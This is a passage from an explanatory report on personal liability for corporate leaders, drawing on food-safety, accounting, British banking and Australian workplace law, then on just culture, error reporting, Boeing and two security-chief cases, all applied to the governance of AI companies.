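A negligence rule gives the individual a sharper incentive. Under strict liability, being careful reduces the employee's chance of punishment from 4% to 1%. Under a negligence rule, it reduces the chance from 4% to zero. The smallest penalty that makes care worthwhile therefore falls from about $66,700 to

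$2,000 / 0.04 = $50,000.

If personal legal accountability works perfectly, everyone takes care and the state never has to punish anybody. The company still pays for accidents that happen despite this care, so its prices reflect the danger of its product.

The calculation depends on courts being able to tell how careful someone was. If courts make mistakes, managers who fear a wrongful conviction may take wasteful precautions or avoid useful work. A negligence rule for AI would need a reasonably clear standard for testing a model, which is harder to write than a standard for keeping rats out of a warehouse.

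### Four legal versions

Existing laws differ in how much the authorities must prove about what a leader knew.

| Law | The leader's duty | What the authorities must show about the leader's mind | Possible personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine, applied to food and medicines in the United States | Prevent violations within the leader's authority, and correct them | Nothing | A fine and up to a year in prison for a first offence |
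| Certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, United States | Certify that financial reports are accurate, and take responsibility for the controls behind them | For a criminal conviction, that the leader knew the report was deficient | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison if the false certification was wilful |
| Senior Managers and Certification Regime, Britain | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the area assigned to the manager | Nothing beyond the failure to take reasonable steps | An unlimited fine and a ban from the industry |
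| Officers' duties under Australia's model work safety law | Exercise due diligence to ensure that the business meets its safety duties | Nothing for an ordinary breach; recklessness for the most serious offence | Up to five years in prison for recklessness in the original 2011 version, and more in some places now |

### Food warehouses

The US Supreme Court laid the basis for the strictest of these in 1943, in United States v. Dotterweich, a case about mislabelled and adulterated medicines. The Court held that the law could punish someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger."

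The leading case is United States v. Park (1975). John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses, according to the US Supreme Court. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted.

Prosecutors answered that the Food and Drug Administration had already written to Park about filthy conditions at a different warehouse. PastPaperHero's *United States v. Park, 421 U.S. 658 (1975)* explains that much the same staff managed sanitation at both. Park therefore had good reason to doubt that delegation was working. The jury convicted him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The US Supreme Court restored it because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict only if they found that Park had the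 authority and responsibility to deal with the conditions. His job title alone was not enough to convict him, and a leader who had been powerless to prevent the violation would have had a defence.

His fine was $250, but penalties since then have occasionally been much harsher. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran the egg producer behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three months in prison even though prosecutors didn't prove that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

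It is hard to say whether the doctrine has made food safer, because prosecutors seldom use it and food companies also face inspections, lawsuits and the loss of customers. The cases are better evidence about fairness than about deterrence, since they show that a court can hold a distant chief executive responsible without pretending that he caused the problem himself.

### Signing the accounts

When a chief executive and finance chief certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, they state that they have reviewed the report and know of no important falsehood in it. They also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in them. Many companies responded by asking division heads to sign for their own figures, which spread the duty to people who knew the details better.

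The criminal penalties are severe but depend on what a leader knew, which helps those who can credibly say that nobody told them. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Under a rule like the one in Park's case, ignorance would not have been a complete defence.

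Research on financial reporting is mixed. In June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered leaders of the largest listed companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices barely reacted, whether or not a company certified on time. Investors may already have known which companies' accounts to distrust. The study measured how investors responded to certification, so it can't show whether executives checked their figures more carefully.

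Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) examined companies' financial figures in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. Companies can flatter their profits by adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. This practice increased until 2002 and then fell. But companies can also flatter profits by changing what they do, for example by cutting research or advertising just before the end of the year, and this increased after 2002.

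This pattern suggests that executives cut back on behaviour that might get them into legal trouble and partly made up for it in other ways. Certification may not have been the cause, because the same Act also tightened auditing and the scandals had frightened executives. But a safety certificate would probably have a similar effect. If a chief executive must certify that the company ran certain tests, the company will run them, but it may spend less on tests that the certificate doesn't mention.

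### British banks

Britain's regime has had the most thorough official evaluation of the four. It began as a response to the 2008 financial crisis, after which a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," the commission wrote, as quoted in the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). That evaluation is by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The PRA shares responsibility for the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

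The regime started with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve senior managers before they start work. These managers include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the outside directors who chair important board committees. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator can punish them if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

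Firms must themselves certify each year that other staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs. A firm that hires a senior manager or certified employee must get references covering the previous six years, so that people can't hide a bad record by changing firms. Separate rules require banks to hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for some years, so that the bank can cancel the payment if a problem emerges.

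The PRA surveyed 140 firms and their senior managers, interviewed practitioners and examined its own records. The survey answers were much more encouraging than the records.

| What people said | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry | Firms reported disciplining senior managers 16 times in about four and a half years, across some 7,850 senior roles |
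| About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account | The PRA had investigated 26 people since January 2016, and enforcement up to then mostly concerned breaches of the older rules |
| Firms said they considered these responsibilities when they set pay | Nearly 400 incidents led firms to cut bonuses from 2014 to 2018, but the data did not confirm that the regime had added to this |
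| The PRA considered its approval process an effective screen | It had never formally refused an applicant, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020 |

The 16 disciplinary reports amount to about one a year for every 2,200 senior roles. Perhaps senior bankers behaved very well, or perhaps firms let them resign quietly or didn't report them. The PRA called the number modest but admitted it could not say what number would be right.

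Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the roughly 120 firms that responded are less than 10% of the 1,500 involved. The sample size isn't much of a problem, since a random sample of 120 firms would estimate a figure of 95% to within about four points. A bigger worry is that the firms were answering their own regulator, and the managers were judging a system designed to control them. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason. The FCA's review had a similar limitation because it relied on interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms, and the FCA did not validate what they said, according to Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report*.

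The PRA also cites a survey of bank and building society employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence than the managers' opinion of themselves, because most of the respondents weren't leaders. But the survey covers only the period after the regime began, includes no comparison with an unregulated industry, and measures employees' impressions rather than misconduct.

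Punishment has been rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime from March 2016 to September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The person fined was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. He paid the two regulators about £640,000 in 2018 and kept his job.

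A later case came closer to what the regime's designers intended. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. His responsibilities were on record before the failure, so the PRA didn't have to work out afterwards who was responsible. He was held accountable for how well he had supervised the work rather than for the breakdown itself.

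The small number of fines doesn't show whether the regime works, because there would be few fines if it deterred everyone, but also if everyone ignored it because regulators never used it. The survey answers are the main reason to think that people haven't ignored it. The PRA also uses the regime mainly for routine supervision. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said in 2018 that when supervisors set priorities they would ask "which senior manager is on the hook to deliver them". If managers act on such questions, the regime may work without many investigations.

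### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The government now thinks much of the regime's paperwork is unnecessary. After a consultation that opened in July 2025 and received 58 responses, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded that several of the statutory requirements do not improve governance or conduct. Ministers and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms.

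The early changes were small. For example, the FCA (2026) extended the validity of criminal records checks from three months to six. Most of the changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026).

In October 2026, the regulators proposed larger changes, including an end to formal certification for about 139,000 people. Firms would still have to check that these employees were competent and suitable. For some senior posts, a firm would vet the candidate itself and notify the regulators instead of waiting for their approval. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. The FCA also acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer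 ways to prevent problems, which would raise risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry about the appointments that firms would vet themselves.

The final rules should follow in the first half of 2027. They depend partly on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which was still before the House of Commons in late November.

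The reforms keep the duties of senior managers, including those whom regulators no longer approve in advance. Most respondents to the Treasury's consultation wanted this too. Firms with many certified staff complained of thousands of yearly assessments that added little, and several said the certificate had become a formality. A minority thought certification reinforced accountability below the top level and that standards would slip without it, especially at smaller firms.

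The regime's costs are much better documented than its benefits. Going by the FCA's figures, firms spend around £430 million a year on it, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the scandals it prevents. Cutting the annual certificates seems reasonable, since many of the firms issuing them saw little value in them. The case for cutting regulators' approval of senior managers is weaker. The PRA had never formally refused anyone, but the 98 withdrawn applications may include candidates who would have been refused.

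### Australian workplaces

Australia's model work health and safety law took effect in several jurisdictions in 2012. Every state and territory has since adopted it except Victoria, which kept its own statute. The law places duties on the business and a separate duty of due diligence on each "officer", roughly a director or someone who makes decisions affecting a large part of the business.

The law explains what this means in practice. An officer must take reasonable steps to:

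- keep up to date on safety matters
- understand the business's operations and their hazards
- make sure that the business has and uses the resources and processes to control those risks
- make sure that reports of incidents and hazards reach someone who responds in time
- make sure that the business has processes for complying with its legal duties, and carries them out
- check that all this is really happening.

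An officer can breach this duty even if nobody gets hurt, and a court can convict the officer without convicting the company. A chief executive who has never asked how dangerous incidents reach him already risks conviction, whatever his intentions. Some states, including New South Wales, also ban insurance and indemnities for fines under the law, so officers can't pass their fines on to an insurer or the company, as could happen in the early-release example.

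One early prosecution of a manager failed because he had too little authority. In 2012, a truck driver died at a site run by Kenoss Contractors in Canberra after his vehicle touched or came too close to a power line. Prosecutors charged the company and its project manager, Munir Al-Hasani. The court found that he managed projects but did not take part in decisions about the whole business or a substantial part of it, so he was not an officer and did not have an officer's duty. The company, already in liquidation, was fined A$1.1 million.

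Australia's rate of workplace deaths has fallen, but the timing is weak evidence that the law is the reason. According to Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, the rate was about 3 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2007, about 2 in 2011 and about 1.4 in 2022. It fell by a third in the four years before the law and by slightly less in the eleven years after. Employment was also moving out of dangerous industries, and machinery was improving. Comparing Victoria, which kept its older statute, with the other states would be a better test, but that statute can also make officers liable, so the laws differ less than they seem to.

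The evidence is stronger for enforcement in general. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

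Because the inspections were assigned at random, they almost certainly caused the improvement. But any fines fell on companies, and inspectors also point out hazards that managers haven't noticed. The study therefore supports enforcing safety law, but it doesn't show how much a chief executive's personal liability would add.

### What seems to make personal duties work

None of this evidence isolates the effect of personal liability on serious accidents, but the theory and the cases give some idea of which designs are likely to work.

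Naming the responsible person in advance changes behaviour before anything goes wrong. In the hospital case, the safety staff objected to the release, but it may have been unclear who had to respond. If the law had required the company to name one executive to answer such objections, that person would have known before the release that ignoring them was risky. Naming somebody only after the attack would have been too late to protect the hospital and made it easy to pick a scapegoat.

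The named person also needs the power to do the job. Park had authority over the warehouses, but Al-Hasani lacked authority over the business. If an AI company made its head of safety answerable for dangerous releases but let the chief executive overrule that person, the head of safety could be punished for harm they couldn't prevent. The duty would have to fall on whoever makes the final decision. Some respondents to HM Treasury raised a related concern that having fewer senior roles would leave gaps or put too much responsibility on the remaining managers.

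A "reasonable steps" standard fits what Polinsky and Shavell recommend, because a careful manager can be confident of avoiding punishment. It also avoids the weakness of requiring proof of knowledge, since failing to ask is itself a failure to take reasonable steps. But managers may spend their effort proving that they were careful. A bank executive who keeps every email about a risk may be well protected in court without having reduced the risk.

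Penalties also have to be likely enough to deter. If the chance of detection in the early-release example fell from 10% to 1%, even the $250 million personal fine would have an expected cost of only $2.5 million, and the chief executive would skip the tests. More inspections would then deter as effectively as a larger fine, with less risk of ruining someone wrongly convicted.

Finally, the company should remain liable. If only individuals faced penalties, a company could keep the profits of a risky release, pay its chief executive well for taking the blame and hire another. Company liability gives shareholders and directors a reason to want a careful leader. In the TSB case, regulators fined both the bank and Abarca, although the bank's fine was about 600 times as large.

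However, Hamdani and Klement argue that extremely harsh company penalties can discourage professional firms from looking for misconduct by their own members. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its criminal conviction over Enron, and a partner who expects the discovery of one crime to destroy the firm may avoid looking for misconduct.

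## How blaming individuals can make organisations less safe

A nurse who expects to lose her job over a mistake may not report that she gave a patient the wrong dose. Organisations learn about most dangers from the people who work closest to those dangers, so making these people afraid of blame can make an organisation more dangerous, even if it also makes them more careful.

### Two ways to explain an error

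In the British Medical Journal in 2000, the psychologist James Reason drew the best-known contrast between the person approach and the system approach to human error. Investigators who take the person approach look for whoever made the mistake and attribute it to carelessness, inattention or forgetfulness. Those who take the system approach assume that people will make mistakes even in the best organisations, and ask what made a particular mistake likely and why nothing caught it.

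Suppose a hospital keeps two drugs in nearly identical bottles, and a nurse near the end of a double shift picks up the wrong one. Under the person approach, the hospital disciplines the nurse, and her replacement works the same shifts with the same bottles. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarises Reason's argument that blaming a person is easier and more satisfying than blaming an institution, but that it separates the act from its context and so makes recurring traps hard to find.

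Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in all the slices line up. *It is time to talk about people* explains his distinction between active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or machine, and latent failures, which are weaknesses already present in the system. If three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, one error in 1,000 gets past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Halving a nurse's errors would halve the harm, while adding a fourth such check would cut it by 90%.

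### Just culture and three hard cases

Reason made just culture one of the five components of a good safety culture. A just culture protects honest reporting of errors and reserves punishment for recklessness, concealment and intent to harm. This keeps the system approach from excusing everybody, as it would if taken to an extreme.

Imagine three employees of the AI company in the hospital case, in the weeks before it releases the model.

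An engineer runs the safety tests on last week's version of a model because two files have almost the same name. She notices the next day and tells her manager. Under a just culture, the company doesn't punish her for this honest slip. It renames the files and thanks her, because without her report nobody would have known that the tests were run on the wrong version.

The case is harder when someone knowingly breaks a rule. Suppose a tester has three days for five days' work and skips a required second check. His colleagues did the same before the last two releases, and managers praised them for finishing on time. Reason recommended a substitution test, in which the company asks whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the tester achieves little, and the company should look at the deadline and at whoever set it. If he had plenty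 of time and knew that the check mattered, his conduct starts to look reckless. Leniency has a real drawback here, because people soon treat a rule as optional if they can break it without consequences.

An organisation with a just culture punishes a manager who knows that an AI model failed a test but tells the board it passed. It does so even if the model never harms anyone, because the lie hides the problem from the people who could have fixed it.

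In each case the judgement depends on what the person did and knew, not on how much damage followed. This standard is hard to keep to after a disaster. If criminals used the untested model to attack a hospital, few people would want to hear that the engineer had only mixed up two files. It also matters who applies the rule, because the manager who set the three-day deadline has an obvious interest in finding the tester reckless.

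### What happens to reporting

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that, across eight hospital units, detected drug error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to be making more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

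Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to interview and observe the staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units with the most reported mistakes, nurses told him that it was normal to document mistakes and that they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. Staff elsewhere had different experiences. "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad," said one nurse quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

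Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. If one unit makes 100 errors and reports 5% of them, while another makes 60 and reports 90%, the first has 5 errors on record and the second has 54. The safer unit's recorded count is almost eleven times as high.

The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. The well-liked managers might have run busier wards with sicker patients. The interviews are the main reason to accept Edmondson's explanation, because the interviewer couldn't have steered them towards a result he didn't know about. Her finding also complicates hospital research that uses fewer reported errors as a sign of safer care.

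American aviation has relied on protected reporting for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

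NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it still waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. The engineer who mixed up the files would qualify for this kind of protection, but the tester who knowingly skipped a check would not.

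NASA has received more than two million reports, so people will evidently report their own mistakes when it is safe to do so. The number of accidents the reports have prevented is much harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most errors they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. Most of the new reports concerned minor events, but reports of aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow also rose, from 15 to between 40 and 50. If such incidents were about as common in both years, controllers had previously reported only about a third of them. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase.

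Evidence about what happens after a prosecution is thinner. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a December 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's airport. According to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, controllers' incident reports then fell by about half. This is consistent with the Danish figures, but it comes from one country with no comparison group, and the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

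### When blame costs more than it saves

Blame may still be worthwhile if it makes people careful enough. Suppose 100 hazards arise in an organisation each year, and staff report 60 of them, which managers then fix. That leaves 40. Managers now start punishing anyone who causes a hazard. People take more care, so only 80 hazards arise, but the share that staff report and managers fix falls from 60% to 30%. The number left unfixed is

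80 × (1 − 0.30) = 56.

The organisation has become more dangerous, although its staff make fewer mistakes. To break even, the reporting rate *r* would have to satisfy

80 × (1 − *r*) = 40,

which gives 50%. Blame helps if reporting stays above that rate and does harm if it falls below.

The managers would probably think their policy had worked, because the number of reports had fallen from 60 a year to 24 (30% of 80).

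How much reporting an organisation can lose before blame makes it less safe depends on how much it had at the start. In this table, blame always prevents 20 of the 100 hazards.

| Share reported and fixed before | Hazards left unfixed before | Reporting rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 87.5% |
| 60% | 40 | 50% |
| 40% | 60 | 25% |
| 20% | 80 | 0% |

Even a little blame can make an organisation with excellent reporting less safe. Where staff report only a fifth of hazards, blame can't make things worse, because there is so little reporting to lose. That may be why harsh managers often see no harm in their approach. But even if reporting stayed at 20%, blame would only reduce the unfixed hazards from 80 to 64, while raising the reporting rate to 60% would reduce them to 40.

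These numbers are invented, and every hazard is counted as equally serious. Blame might do more good than this if it mainly deterred the worst behaviour, which people are unlikely to report anyway. That is roughly the reason for punishing only recklessness and concealment. If such a policy prevented only 5 hazards and left reporting at 60%, 38 hazards would remain unfixed, slightly fewer than with no punishment.

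### Boeing changes its chief executive

Blame can also stop an organisation from learning by making the problem seem solved. For example, the aircraft maker Boeing's troubles continued after it replaced its leader.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight-control program called MCAS, which many pilots didn't know about, pushed the planes' noses down. On 23 December 2019 Boeing (2019) announced that Dennis Muilenburg had resigned as chief executive and that its directors considered new leadership necessary "to restore confidence in the Company". Reuters' *Boeing fires CEO Muilenburg to restore confidence amid 737 crisis* described his departure as a firing.

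The new chief executive, David Calhoun, had been on Boeing's board since 2009, so he was one of the directors responsible for supervising Muilenburg when both planes crashed. In the announcement, Boeing promised more openness with regulators and customers but mentioned no change in how it designed, built or inspected aircraft.

Some investigation of Boeing continued after the dismissal. In 2020 Congress passed an aircraft certification law that included an order for an expert panel to examine the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. It reported in February 2024, four years after Calhoun took over, and its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

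Boeing had officially adopted Reason's five components, including just culture, but the panel called its implementation "inadequate and confusing". AIN's *Boeing Missing Key Elements of Safety Culture* (2024) reported that most employees did not show a working understanding of just culture. Some employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting channel, was anonymous and preferred to go to their managers, according to Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024).

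The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who carry out safety checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their unit to make retaliation against them harder. The panel considered this an improvement but found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first.

By then Boeing had had another serious failure. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug had been missing.

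NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) describes how several safeguards failed. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and did not create the required record. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the specialists who were supposed to close such plugs was working. No inspector checked the work because there was no record of it. Workers told investigators that they felt pressure to work too fast and had to do jobs they weren't qualified for, and only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever removed such a plug, according to PBS.

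After 17 months, investigators still didn't know who had refitted the door plug on the Alaska Airlines plane without its bolts (Michigan Public, 2025), but they were able to blame the accident on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. They also said that the FAA had contributed by failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem with its records. Knowing the worker's name would have added little to that explanation. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* makes 19 recommendations, including that Boeing develop a way to identify the conditions behind human errors that get past its checks.

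Boeing's managers had moved two members of the door crew to another factory. One of them called the new posting a "cage" and "Boeing prison". At an August 2024 hearing described in Rosenblatt's *NTSB chair*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the move retaliation and asked what impression it gave other employees. Boeing said it did not discipline people for unintentional mistakes, and its witnesses said they knew nothing about the two workers' situation. Investigators had already heard from employees who were afraid to raise concerns in case the company reassigned them.

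A Boeing manager told the hearing that Speak Up had received well over 2,000 reports that year. As in Edmondson's hospital units, this could be because staff had become more willing to report problems or because there were more problems to report.

The Justice Department was also conducting a criminal investigation, which may have discouraged workers from cooperating fully with the safety investigators, according to AVweb's *NTSB Chair Not Pleased With Boeing’s Cooperation On Door Plug Probe*. Boeing itself had been slow to hand over documents, so the workers' fear of prosecution was at most part of the investigators' difficulty.

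Kelly Ortberg replaced Calhoun as chief executive the day after the hearing ended. Replacing Muilenburg evidently hadn't been enough to solve Boeing's safety problems, though that doesn't prove that dismissing him made the company less safe. Boeing might have had the same problems, or worse ones, if he had stayed. Much of what outsiders later learned about the factory and its reporting system came from investigations that Boeing's board did not control.

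### Blame moves downwards

Mark Forkner, the first person to stand trial over the 737 MAX crashes, was the aircraft's former chief technical pilot, not a chief executive. He had a large role in deciding how much training other pilots would need, and the Justice Department accused him of deceiving the FAA about the flight-control system MCAS. Pilots received brief computer-based training instead of simulator sessions that could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

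Forkner's lawyers told the jury that Boeing's engineers hadn't informed him of changes to the software and that he was a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials. In March 2022 the jurors acquitted him of all charges in less than two hours. Malay Mail's *Former Boeing pilot acquitted in trial over 737 MAX* (2022) noted that he was the only individual prosecutors had charged up to then. The acquittal establishes only that prosecutors hadn't proved their case, not that he was a scapegoat. But Forkner had not decided how much extra training Boeing could afford to sell to airlines, and convicting him would have left that commercial pressure in place.

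The case against the company has ended without a conviction too. In November 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, dismissed the charge at the government's request. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to refuse the request (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene. It turned them down on 31 March (Fifth Circuit, 2026) and declined in May to rehear their appeals (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

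Blame tends to fall on people like Forkner because their names are on the documents and a prosecutor can connect them to a particular statement. A chief executive who set a tight budget two years earlier is much harder to connect to an accident. A company that expects blame can also shift it to somebody else by giving a compliance officer formal responsibility for safety while others control the budget and deadlines.

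### Two security chiefs

Chief security officers are often in this position. They answer for a company's defences against hackers, but other executives set the security budget and decide when products go on sale. Two American cases with very different outcomes have worried them in recent years.

Joe Sullivan was chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2016, when hackers stole the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's data security. Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet, and Uber did not tell the regulator or the public for about a year. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a crime, and in 2023 a judge gave him three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former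 Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the government should have had to prove he had a duty to disclose the information (Bloomberg Law, *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit rejected his arguments in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026, so his conviction stands (*Order List*, 2026).

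Tim Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used in 2020 to get into American government agencies and many businesses. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and SolarWinds, alleging that they had misled investors about how secure the company's systems were. Its evidence included internal documents in which employees had frankly described weaknesses. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the case but allowed some fraud claims about public security statements to proceed, including claims against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025).

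The SEC dropped the rest of the case on 20 November 2025 and can't bring the same claims again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision didn't necessarily reflect its views on other cases. The dismissal leaves Brown with no judgment against him, but the SEC could still sue other security chiefs.

Sullivan's case is easier to judge by the standards of a just culture. The jury found that he had hidden a serious breach from an agency that was investigating Uber's data security, and punishing concealment should make honest reporting more common. It is less clear who else should have been held responsible. Trial evidence indicated that Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, had known about the breach and the payment, but prosecutors never charged him.

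Brown's case was more likely to discourage candour. A security chief has a reason not to commission a frank internal assessment if a regulator can quote it against them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared security chiefs would stop documenting vulnerabilities. The SEC could fairly have answered that it objected to public statements that contradicted the documents, not to writing the documents. But a nervous employee can remove the contradiction by correcting the public statement or by not writing the document, and not writing it is usually less trouble. Nobody seems to have measured whether security chiefs wrote less after 2023.

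At an AI company, the equivalent document would be a memo in which a safety researcher warns that a model could help criminals attack a hospital. If the memo mainly creates legal risk for whoever receives it, managers may tell researchers to raise such concerns only in conversation. The chief executive can then truthfully deny having seen a written warning.

### How far this applies to chief executives

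Nearly all the evidence about reporting comes from nurses, pilots and air traffic controllers. They work under conditions that other people set, often have seconds to act, and usually don't intend their errors. A chief executive who cuts the testing budget has weeks to decide, has expert advice and can reverse the decision, so it is hard to call the cut a slip.

Reason's own theory supports this reply. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* lists poor management decisions among his latent failures. If a budget cut makes each of the three checks in the earlier example miss 30% of errors instead of 10%, then 27 errors in 1,000 (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get through instead of one, even though nobody on the ward has become less careful. An investigation that follows the system approach honestly will often lead to whoever made the cut, so Reason's argument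 for protecting nurses can't be used to protect every executive.

Punishing a chief executive also needn't frighten the staff. If he read his safety team's objections and overruled them without a good reason, punishing him gives the team no reason to keep quiet next time. It might even encourage them to speak up, since executives would take their objections more seriously.

But the reply has limits, because chief executives control information as well as decisions. Reports from the whole company pass through their offices on the way to the board, the regulator and the public, so a chief executive who is afraid to admit problems can do more damage than many nurses with the same fear. Suppose staff report 60 of 100 hazards and the chief executive normally has all 60 fixed. If he comes to fear that admitting a problem will be used against him personally, and suppresses half of the reports, the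 number of unfixed hazards rises from 40 to 70. He may also start to punish people who bring him bad news, and then staff will report fewer than 60.

Which of these effects is larger probably depends on what triggers the penalty. A chief executive who faces punishment whenever his company discloses a serious incident has a reason to disclose fewer, while one who faces punishment for hiding incidents or failing to ask about them has a reason to find out more. This is an inference from incentives, because no study of boardrooms is comparable to Edmondson's study of hospital units.

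The argument for treating leaders more strictly than front-line staff applies to people who control budgets and deadlines, and a job title is a poor guide to who those people are. Brown and Sullivan were both senior, but a security chief who can't delay a product or increase his own budget is in some respects closer to the mechanic in Renton than to the chief executive.

The substitution test also works less well for senior leaders. Suppose the chief executive in the hospital case says that a rival was about to release a similar model and that any other AI executive would also have overruled the safety staff. He may be right. A similar answer would be a good defence for the tester who had three days to do five days' work, because he had no say over his deadline. But the chief executive set the release date himself and could have moved it.

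## Proposals to hold AI executives personally responsible

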